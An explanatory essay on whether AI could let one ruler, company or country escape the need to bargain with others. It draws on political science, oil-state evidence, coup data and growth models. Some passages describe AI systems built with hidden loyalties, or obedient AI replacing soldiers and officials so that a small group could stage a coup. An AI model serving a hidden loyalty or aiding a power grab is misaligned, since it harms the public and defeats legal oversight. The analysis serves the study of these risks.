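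MacAskill has argued that moral progress depends partly on people having to defend their views in public against others who can answer back, and that a dictatorship would remove this pressure. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that the pressure might disappear even if power stayed dispersed, because AI systems built to persuade could crowd out honest debate. A wise enough ruler might also set up something better than public debate, but this assumes that the ruler is already wise, whereas equals can correct someone who isn't.

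### Who would end up ruling

According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the people best placed to seize power with AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. MacAskill argues that the struggle to become a global dictator would favour people who are manipulative, callous or sadistic.

Wei Dai agrees that someone who seized power with AI would probably have worse values than one would like, but doubts that they would be worse than the average person's, of which Wei Dai has a fairly low opinion. Past dictators had to outmanoeuvre rivals and dominate other people, often for decades. Wei Dai thinks a ruler who relied on AI might need fewer of those skills and more technical understanding, foresight and awareness of how much was at stake.

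Selection for bad traits would not have to be very strong to matter. Suppose one person in a hundred would rule with great cruelty, and that such people are ten times as likely as anyone else to seek and win sole power. The chance of a cruel ruler is then 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%, which is close to the top of Herd's range for a horrible outcome.

How someone gains power probably matters as much as the technology. Someone who stages a coup has shown that they are willing to override everyone else, however good they are at engineering. A company founder who gradually came to control everything because customers kept buying the product would have shown less about their character. Wei Dai's argument gives some reason to doubt that future rulers will resemble Stalin, but little reason to expect them to be unusually kind.

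There is good evidence that a ruler's personal qualities matter more when fewer people can restrain the ruler. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Such deaths happen at roughly random times, so a consistent change in economic growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Jones and Olken found large changes in autocracies, especially where the leader had faced few constraints, and no clear effect in democracies.

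This study measured economic growth, which doesn't show how willing a ruler is to share. Even the autocrats in it depended on generals, officials and foreign governments. If individual rulers mattered that much despite those limits, they would presumably matter more without them. Even someone who accepted Herd's view of the average ruler might not want to risk everything on a single ruler, who could be worse than average.

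### A parliament in one mind

A ruler who was unsure what is right might share power among different moral views even without being generous. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that people in doubt should imagine a parliament where each moral theory they find plausible has delegates in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the delegates decide.

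In the main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals, and 20% to a religious-style ban on pork. If she followed only the most likely theory, she would order the pork pie, which she would enjoy most.

The delegates would choose differently. They bargain as though a lottery will choose the dish, with each dish's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group can then affect the result, so everyone has a reason to look for a compromise. Sixty of the hundred delegates strongly object to the pie, and ten of them also object to the clams, while nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on curry.

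A ruler who used this method would give something to views that had no power of their own. Someone 99% sure that one religion was true would still leave 1% of the seats to other views. If those seats yielded 1% of the reachable galaxies, people whose wants have diminishing returns would have far more than they needed.

But moral uncertainty doesn't always lead to sharing. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers a banker who is 60% confident that it is best to donate to global health and 40% confident that it is best to help future generations. Suppose each view holds that a dollar to its own cause does five times as much good as a dollar to the other. A popular rule tells people to maximise expected moral value, which means multiplying the value of an action on each theory by the probability of that theory and adding up the results. If h% of the money goes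 to health, the total is

0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

This is largest when h is 100, so health gets everything, even if the banker is only 51% confident in that view. Lloyd finds this implausible and argues for treating the theories as owners of property, so that health gets 60% of the money, future generations get 40%, and the two can trade. A ruler who followed the expected-value rule might be very unsure about the right use of the universe and still devote all of it to one thing.

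*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) examines a version of the parliament that uses Nash's solution and gives more credible theories more bargaining power. Lloyd notes a problem with it. When two theories in one person's head fail to agree, there is no fact about what each would get, so someone has to choose their outside options. A ruler who is supposed to be bound by the bargain would therefore also decide how strong each side is.

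The parliament's membership also depends on the ruler's beliefs, so a religion with a billion followers gets no delegates if the ruler is certain that it is false. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their parliament could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as real assemblies sometimes do. A ruler could then steer the result by choosing the order of the votes. The method may be a good guide for a conscientious person, but it doesn't give anyone else the power to refuse the ruler's decisions.

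### Deals with agents nobody can reach

A stranger reason for a sole ruler to share comes from decision theory. Suppose a person has to choose whether to cooperate with an exact copy of themselves in another room. Neither can affect the other, but both will make the same choice. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, so this person should cooperate. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their act causes, so the copy's choice gives this person no reason to cooperate.

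If the universe is large enough, it may contain huge numbers of agents who reason in similar ways. Forethought considers a ruler who can spend money either on private projects or on something that many of these agents also value, such as civilizations of happy people. A ruler who chooses the shared good gets evidence that the others choose it too. Cooperation without any contact or influence is called acausal.

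Whether it pays depends on a ratio:

(similar agents who share the ruler's public aims) / (similar agents who share the ruler's private aims)

Suppose the ruler values a dollar spent on the shared good one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent privately. Spending on the shared good is then worthwhile if the ratio is above five billion. Forethought thinks it could be far higher, because a private aim such as making copies of oneself appeals to almost nobody else. Even a weak correlation between the ruler's choice and each distant agent's choice could suffice if there were enough of these agents.

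On Earth, moral public goods get little funding unless many people share power and someone makes them all pay. Acausal cooperation would require neither shared power nor enforcement. A ruler's decision to keep the money would be evidence that everyone similar had kept it too, so the ruler would gain nothing by free-riding.

Wei Dai has raised this possibility in reply to MacAskill's claim that a dictator would have nobody to trade with. Wei Dai also worries that a competitive world might never do the careful philosophy needed to discover such opportunities. But these points favour a sole ruler only if the ruler is likely to do the philosophy better, and the temptations of comfort and flattery make that doubtful.

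The argument works only if the distant agents exist, their choices are correlated with the ruler's, and the ruler accepts a disputed theory of rational choice, all of which are uncertain. Forethought's researchers disagree about how large the ratio is. The people under the ruler would benefit only if they wanted what the distant agents want. Forethought suggests that civilizations capable of this reasoning might mostly share an interest in survival, growth and knowledge. A ruler could then cooperate with all of them and still leave a human minority with nothing.

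### Gifts and rights

Even a generous ruler would give people what the ruler thinks they need, whereas people who bargain decide for themselves what they want and can turn down a deal that doesn't provide it. A ruler who regards prayer as a waste of time might give a monastery excellent heating but no chapel. In the debate with Herd, cousin_it warns that a ruler might impose conversion therapy on gay people, sincerely believing that it helped them.

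A sole ruler's gifts would work best for people with common wants. Almost any ruler knows that people like food, health and money, and could provide these without asking. Someone with a rare moral view is much more likely to want something the ruler would never think of or would find pointless. People with such views would gain most from trade.

A ruler could avoid some of this by giving people money or land and letting them trade with one another. Moral trade could then continue on whatever share of the world the ruler gave away, but the owners would keep their property only as long as the ruler allowed it. Herd expects secure rulers to avoid committing to a fixed path, because doing so would mean giving up freedom. Herd means this to be reassuring, since a ruler who hasn't committed can still correct early mistakes. But a ruler who values that freedom will be just as reluctant to promise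 never to take a gift back.

The ruler could also change what people want. Forethought thinks the population of a future dictatorship would probably support its leader, because the leader could have designed them to. Everyone might then be satisfied with what they received, and the ruler could truthfully claim to give people what they want.

Advanced AI might turn what a ruler gives voluntarily into a right that the ruler cannot revoke. Forethought describes an AI system whose goal is to enforce a constitution, with copies stored in several places and the original brought back from time to time to check that later versions have not drifted from that goal. If such a system commanded the police and army, and the ruler could not alter it, people could rely on keeping their property and refuse bad offers. The ruler would then need their consent to use what they owned, and so would no longer be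 a sole ruler in that respect.

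## Why rulers have needed many people, and what AI changes

Every ruler so far has needed other people, including farmers to grow food, clerks to collect taxes and soldiers to fight. These people could bargain by withholding their work. Some writers on AI argue that ordinary people have much of their current freedom and comfort because rulers need them, and that AI could end that need.

The argument has three premises. First, rulers share wealth and rights mainly with people whose work, taxes, military service or obedience they need. Second, advanced AI could supply all of these instead. Third, if rulers no longer needed people, nothing else, such as law, habit or goodwill, would keep them bargaining.

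### Two versions of the argument

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little by educating its people, because it doesn't depend on taxing what they earn. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on AI revenue to behave in the same way. Companies would no longer have to attract staff with high salaries and free meals. Land, energy and computing capacity would keep their value, and their owners could go on trading with one another. Everyone else would lose the income that now lets them influence what the economy produces.

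They expect the change to begin in offices. A company would first hire fewer junior staff, then lay off the existing ones, then replace their managers, because a firm that held back would lose business to competitors. Regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow this.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run. As AI takes over more of the work, people lose influence over all three, and each loss worsens the others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use the profits to lobby against laws that would slow it.

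This second version supports only part of the case about concentrated power. It gives a reason to expect most people to lose bargaining power, but that power might go to many competing organisations, or to no one in particular. Both works also rely mainly on arguments about incentives. Political scientists have used historical evidence to test whether rulers share because they have to.

### Votes granted under threat of revolt

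In the nineteenth century, rich elites in several Western countries gave poorer people the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a solution to a commitment problem. An elite facing revolution could promise to share its wealth, but it could break that promise once the danger had passed. Extending the vote made the promise believable because poorer people could then vote to tax the rich.

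Suppose that 80% of people are poor and earn 50 units a year each, while the rich earn 300 each, so the average income is 100. The government can tax at most 40% of income, because above that people would switch to work it can't tax, and it divides the revenue equally among everyone. In a democracy, the poor majority would choose the 40% tax, which would leave each poor person with 70. A revolution would destroy half the economy but give the poor everything left, or 62.5 each. The poor would therefore prefer a revolution to living on 50, but they would prefer democracy to both.

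The rich would prefer to keep power and hand out money only when a revolt is possible. Let q be the chance that it is possible in any given year. Let y be a poor person's income without any help, d their income in a democracy and r their income after a revolution, and let β be the weight people give to next year's income compared with this year's. Temporary payments can prevent a revolt only if

d − β(1 − q)(d − y) ≥ r

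If β is 0.9, the left-hand side is 70 − 18(1 − q), which reaches 62.5 when q is about 58%. If a revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, the poor expect payments often enough that waiting is worth 66.4 a year, so they don't revolt. If it is possible in only one year out of ten, waiting is worth 53.8, and the rich have to extend the vote.

So the poor are more likely to get the vote if they are usually too disorganised to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Britain and France extended the vote, while Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state long before it became a full democracy.

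The threshold is less sharp than it looks. If the poor expect to get the vote the next time they can revolt, they may accept a payment this time, which gives the rich a reason to delay. In the example, this can happen when q is between about 12% and 58%. A later working paper by Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), also titled *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, corrected the proposition that contains the threshold.

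In this model, AI could strengthen or weaken the bargaining power of the poor. If automation cut a poor person's earnings from 50 to 10 and the rich gained the difference, half the economy would still be worth 62.5 to each of the poor, so they would have much more to gain from a revolution. But if automated policing made revolt impossible, q would be zero, and the rich would have no reason to offer money or votes. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. For countries that are already democracies, the main question is whether AI would make that assumption false.

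Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the theory on the British general election of 1831, which was effectively a referendum on extending the vote. Farm labourers had rioted across the English countryside in the months before the election. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots happened within ten kilometres of each of 244 constituencies, and compared the counts with the swing to pro-reform candidates since the previous year's election. Their simplest estimates suggest that local riots explain about half of the swing.

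Places with riots might have differed from other places in ways that also affected the vote. Aidt and Franck therefore made a second set of estimates from each constituency's travel time to the Kent village where the riots began, because the unrest spread along the roads. These estimates were larger and could account for the whole swing. The riots also did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before they peaked.

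This is good evidence that fear of unrest can change votes, but it fits the model badly in one respect, because the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Great Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mainly by adding men with some property. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves say that in their model, a reform that leaves the poor in the minority has no value as a commitment.

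Other evidence on the Act is mixed. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied how members of parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831, when it passed by 302 votes to 301. They found that peaceful campaigning and political advantage both played an important part, and that violence in towns had some influence but violence in the countryside did not. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread the statements by Prime Minister Earl Grey that they cite to support their case.

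The later reforms fit better. The act of 1867 followed riots in Hyde Park and increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. The gains from reform varied, however, and Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality.

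### How many supporters a ruler needs

Even rulers who don't fear revolution need some supporters. According to selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in a 2003 book, rulers' policies depend on how many supporters they need. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power.

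Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units of money, enough to pay for a network of clinics worth 2 units to every citizen. If the ruler depends on 100 supporters, paying them 10 units each will please them more than the clinics would. If the ruler depends on 1,000 supporters, each could get only 1 unit in cash, so the clinics are the better way to keep them loyal, and everyone else can use the clinics too.

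Supporters are most loyal when they are easy to replace. If a ruler needs 100 people out of a selectorate of 100,000, a supporter who helps a rival into power has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. The ruler can therefore keep most of the country's revenue.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added revolutions and what they call free resources, meaning income such as oil revenue or foreign aid that doesn't depend on citizens' work. A ruler who relies on taxes loses money by banning meetings and censoring news, because isolated and uninformed people produce less. A ruler with free resources can do both without losing that income, and so make it harder for opponents to organise. Revenue from an automated economy would also be a free resource.

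AI might also shrink the winning coalition by doing the work of officials and officers. Members of a coalition usually resist a purge because none of them can be sure of surviving it. Saddam Hussein carried one out in July 1979, six days after he became president of Iraq. At a meeting of leading officials, he read out the names of 68 supposed plotters, one at a time, while armed guards removed them. Those who remained cheered, and the regime executed 22 of the people named. But he still needed the guards and enough loyal officials to run the country afterwards, and a ruler with capable AI systems might not.

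Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Their outcome measure was an index of freedoms and information that help people organise, based on indicators such as civil liberties and the number of radios. They looked at countries where unrest had grown over the previous five years. Among those with the smallest coalitions, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. In countries with large coalitions, the extra income made no significant difference.

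The test has weaknesses. General strikes count as a sign of both unrest and freedom of assembly, so the measures of cause and effect overlap. The theory also implies that oil should make little difference when unrest is falling, but oil on its own still had a significant negative effect in those years.

Critics have also questioned whether coalition size matters separately from democracy in general. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the 2003 book used a statistical method equivalent to leaving democracy out of the analysis. When they corrected it, 33 of the 70 results they checked lost statistical significance or reversed. They also found that the book's estimate of almost 13.5 extra years of life expectancy under the largest coalitions was more than four times too high.

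*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests without that method. In those tests, coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private benefits. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that leaders provide less the longer they stay in power, but that coalition size matters more. The general idea has held up fairly well, though the people who proposed it ran most of the tests, and none of the tests includes a ruler whose coalition was close to zero.

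### What oil states show

The closest parallel to a government funded by AI revenue is one funded by oil. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had a single autocrat throughout that period. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

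Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring, because a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later, and because AI-run surveillance and cheap armed drones could prevent such threats from arising.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for differences in income. Ross suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low and pay for larger security forces, and lets countries grow richer without the education and industrial jobs that often lead people to demand a say in government.

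Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich countries might have been autocracies anyway. They followed countries over time, some from 1800, and found that growing resource income did not generally make a country less democratic. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appears in the same data after the 1970s. Foreign companies had taken most of the profits until governments seized control of their oil industries, and the money then began to keep rulers in power.

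If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who receives the income. AI profits go first to private companies, so a government would get them only through taxes or ownership. A company with enough of that income might depend less on the public while the government still needed taxpayers.

Democracies seem to cope much better with oil. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already highly democratic did not. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's results for large coalitions. These findings suggest that AI revenue would do the most harm in autocracies and in democracies where the checks on leaders were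 already weak.

The comparison with oil states probably understates the danger from AI in two ways. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but even the richest oil monarch has to pay people to patrol streets, collect debts and arrest ministers, and hope that they obey. AI might do that work instead. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives the state a reason to develop its people's skills, whereas AI is more likely to keep improving.

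### Soldiers and the power to disobey

Governments that need large armies have a reason to offer their soldiers something in return. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men for the Vietnam War who were too young to vote. How many soldiers a government needs depends on technology. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth.

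Conscription doesn't reliably lead to democracy, as Prussia and the Soviet Union showed. People have also kept their rights after governments stopped needing them as soldiers. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and most of Western Europe did after the Cold War, and nobody lost the vote as a result. This is some of the best evidence against the third premise. But those governments still needed people's taxes and work, and their smaller armies were still made up of citizens.

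Even a small army can refuse to obey. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. Most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to be on the winning side. Their private opinions of the president may hardly matter, because they will all obey if they expect each other to, and all join the coup if they expect the plotters to win.

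In August 1991, the plotters against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they still needed people willing to carry out their orders. Troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. By 2023 their updated list had almost 500, and about half had succeeded. These figures leave out plots that the plotters abandoned because they expected the army to refuse, so they understate how much the need for cooperation protects against coups. They are also a poor guide to the chance of a coup in a rich, long-established democracy, since most of the attempts were in poorer countries with weaker institutions.

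Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. If machines replaced soldiers and officials, leaders could insist on systems loyal to them personally. Developers might also give systems hidden loyalties, or a few people might have access to much better AI than anyone else. They recommend that AI systems obey the law over any individual, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable ones.

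We can infer little from past coups about how often this would succeed, because their leaders had to win over armed people. The change could also make coups harder. A well-designed AI system would refuse an illegal order whoever seemed to be winning, whereas a frightened officer may join a coup because it seems to be winning. Whether a system refused would depend on who designed it and who could alter it.

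### How much rulers still need workers

Workers still receive about half of the world's income. The International Labour Organization put their share at 52.3% in 2024, 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers received 53.8% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The decline began long before current AI systems, and it is small compared with what Drago and Laine predict.

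Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provided about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies grew to provide a share similar to oil's in those two countries, governments would depend much less on what ordinary people earn.

In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages eventually collapse as machines learn to do nearly every task. But if machines stop taking over new tasks while people can still do some that machines can't, wages fall sharply and later recover. Forecasts of people's bargaining power therefore depend heavily on whether the last few tasks can be automated.

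Labour's share of income is an imperfect measure of that power. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny part of national income, but a country can't run airlines without them. Yet when about 13,000 American controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors and military controllers kept many flights running. Bargaining power depends on how much an employer or government would lose if people stopped working, and capable machines can reduce that loss before they replace anyone. Wages might therefore be a poor early sign of lost bargaining power, because people could keep their jobs for years after a strike stopped being a serious threat.

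### When consent becomes cheap

A government might still need people's votes but find them much easier to get. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models an elite that needs a majority for every policy and can pay to change public opinion. Each period the elite prefers one of two policies, and its preference may change in the next. It gains H if it gets its way. The cost of persuasion, c(x), rises ever faster with the share of the public, x, whose minds it has to change. In the last period the elite will therefore change at most a share Δ, where

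c(Δ) = H

If the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the share of the public won over, cutting that cost to a quarter of its former level doubles the share an elite can afford to win over, for example from 20% to 40%.

In this model a single elite never gains by moving opinion further from an even split. Suppose 70% of people support the policy it wants today, but there is an even chance that it will want the other one tomorrow. If the elite values tomorrow as much as today, it does best to reduce support for its own policy to about 63%. It still has a majority, and a later change of policy would be cheaper, so its expected spending on persuasion falls by a third. As persuasion gets cheaper, opinion moves towards an even split more quickly.

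If two rival elites take turns in power, an evenly divided public is also easy for the other side to win over. Each elite then has some reason to build a majority so large that reversing it would be too expensive for its rival. Cheaper persuasion can therefore either increase or reduce polarization, depending on where opinion starts and how strong these incentives are.

Kunievsky's model shows how people could keep the vote but lose most of the bargaining power it gives them. If an elite can cheaply change what voters want, it has less need to offer them anything. But the model assumes that persuasion works, and the public in it has no way to resist. Real voters hear from many sides, may stop trusting messages they suspect are manipulative, and could use AI to check what politicians tell them.

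### Could people keep rights without being needed?

Many people already have rights that don't depend on their usefulness. Retired people do little paid work and could not fight a war, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on their pensions and health care. They vote, and younger people expect to be old one day. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and party competition also helped to extend the vote, especially to women. These cases count against any claim that rulers share wealth or power only with people who could overthrow them.

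Pensioners are weaker evidence about a world in which nearly everyone has become unnecessary, because they can rely on courts and officials whose work the government still needs, and on working relatives who would be angry if their pensions stopped. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a government could manage without any of these people. But even after machines became better workers, someone would have to break the constitution, and officials, judges and rival leaders could object while they still held their posts.

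Drago and Laine reply that competition would gradually weaken such protections. A state that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind one that didn't. This is plausible for countries in an arms race, but the burden would shrink as the economy grew. Incomes that cost 20% of today's output would cost only 2% of an economy ten times as large. A government might still refuse to pay, but it would find it harder to argue that it couldn't afford to.

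Another objection is that people will always want other people to do some jobs. Most parents, for example, would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that parents without incomes couldn't pay for one, and that governments would no longer have a reason to fund schools. This is a good answer about incentives to train workers, but it doesn't cover voters who want schools for their own sake. The law could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge, juror or military commander. The government would then still need the consent of the people in those jobs, even if machines could do the work better, for as long as it obeyed the law.

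AI could also help citizens organise. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and eventually to give everyone an AI system that serves its user's interests. Such systems could help a tenants' group read a planning law or a small union prepare for negotiations. Governments and large companies would have similar tools and far more computing capacity, so citizens would gain only where good advice mattered more than the amount of computing.

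*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate over the information they produce, which AI companies still need. They could ask for payment, reports on how companies use the data, or limits on what the resulting systems may do. Individually, they have little bargaining power, because anyone can copy information almost for free and competition pushes its price towards zero.

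The plan would need legal changes, since competition authorities might treat such an organisation as an illegal cartel. Companies could also look for substitutes. If ten newspapers have similar archives and nine refuse to sell, a company can buy from the tenth. A coalition would therefore have to include nearly everyone who produced a given kind of information, and it could not withhold copies that companies already had.

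Vincent and colleagues expect AI companies to keep needing fresh, honest information from people. This is likely for news and new kinds of scientific data, but less likely for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check answers and AI systems can produce their own training material. Members whose information might soon lose its value would do better to ask for shares in the company than for a yearly fee, because the shares could keep paying after the company stopped needing their information, as long as courts still protected small shareholders.

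## Whether one state or company could outgrow the rest

A ruler who no longer needed soldiers or taxpayers at home would still have to bargain with foreign governments. That would change if one state or company gained a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The lead would also have to last long enough for the leader to use it, because rivals might catch up.

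### Conquest and growth

A state or company could dominate the world by building weapons that rivals could not defend against or retaliate against. Against nuclear powers, it would have to destroy or intercept almost every warhead, since even a few could kill millions of people. A rival that expected it to gain this ability might attack first, as the models of war described earlier imply.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers how the country that leads in AI might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output just by growing faster than everyone else. It would not have to threaten anyone or break any international rule.

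Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this. That leaves much of the question open, because falling behind in industrial capacity could give a rival the same reason to attack first. Even overwhelming wealth might not let a country dominate the others. North Korea produces a tiny fraction of world output, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack. Still, a country that produced 99% of world output could spend far more on missile defence than anyone else could spend on missiles.

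### A lead that widens by itself

Rich economies have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change.

AGI could end this pattern, because a country could use its output to make more workers. Factories would build robots and chips, which would do more work and so pay for still more robots and chips. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. Davidson represents this with the equation

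Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The country's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose k is 0.01, and two countries that don't trade with each other start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
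| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2 | 51 |

The larger country ends up far ahead even though its people are no cleverer and its technology is no better suited to growth. But the equation gives it infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so the equation can describe growth only until something such as energy, raw materials or the limits of technology slows it down.

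Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. That is more than ten times as fast as economies have recently grown. He finds it plausible that output could eventually double within weeks with the best possible technology.

### Trade and supply chains

The equation treats each country as self-contained, but countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, their combined economy would outgrow it.

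Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. With k at 0.01 again, a leader that starts with an output of 6 against the others' 4 has 60 against 10 after fifteen years, so its share rises from 60% to 86%. A leader that starts with 4 against 6 falls behind if the others trade with one another. If they are instead three separate economies of 2 each, the leader has 20 after twenty years and they have 10 in total. A leader with less than half of world output would therefore benefit from keeping the others divided.

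No country has half of world output now, but leading in AI could raise a country's share. Davidson suggests that if the United States gained as much as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution, it would have about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies already have more than half. If together they outgrew the rest of the world, they would still have to bargain with one another but would have little need to bargain with other countries.

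Dependence on trade could also hold a leading country back, since no country can make everything it needs. For example, to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers, the United States would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of world output would stay the same, so it could still outgrow the rest. It could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to separate to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

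Fast growth would make such a loss easier to bear. An economy that has lost two-thirds of its output needs 37 years to recover at 3% annual growth, but only 19 months if output doubles every year. Davidson therefore isn't convinced by this objection.

His example assumes that the break in trade hurts everyone equally. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it and the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output. In semiconductors, at least, China is more exposed to supply disruptions than the United States, according to research described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. This makes a break less risky for the United States than for China, though losing access to Taiwan's factories would hurt both badly.

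### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's inventions to others by sale, copying, spying or independent discovery. Followers can use the leader's results without doing all the hard work of discovery themselves. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt existing technology.

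AI has spread in the same way. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing time, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods to make its R1 model. Customers who buy access to a model can also collect its answers and train another model on them. Physical inventions are hard to protect too, since a rival needs only one robot to take apart and study.

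Trade might spread the technology even without theft. Suppose American companies have the best AI, and German companies have factories and skilled workers. The American companies could use their AI to show the Germans how to build better robots with their existing machines, and both sides would profit. But the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. Because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen elsewhere, even if the United States has a big lead.

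The American government could ban AI sales to other democracies such as Germany, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. The ban would also make Americans poorer, and Davidson thinks many of them would find it unappealing to accept that in order to shut out other democracies. If only one company sold AI, it could charge German factories monopoly prices and keep most of the profit, perhaps enough to buy the factories themselves. Competition between several companies would leave more of the profit with the Germans.

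Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He is less certain about this than about any other part of the argument. He thinks a group of allies is most likely to try, perhaps by extending current chip export controls to keep AGI from authoritarian states. A small group could also seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to control what its companies sell, so a coup could remove one of the main obstacles to domination abroad.

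### Why allies might hesitate

Countries in a winning bloc might worry that they would be the next to fall behind. Davidson imagines a hundred people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine. But then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the remaining twenty-five. If majorities kept excluding minorities in this way, only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

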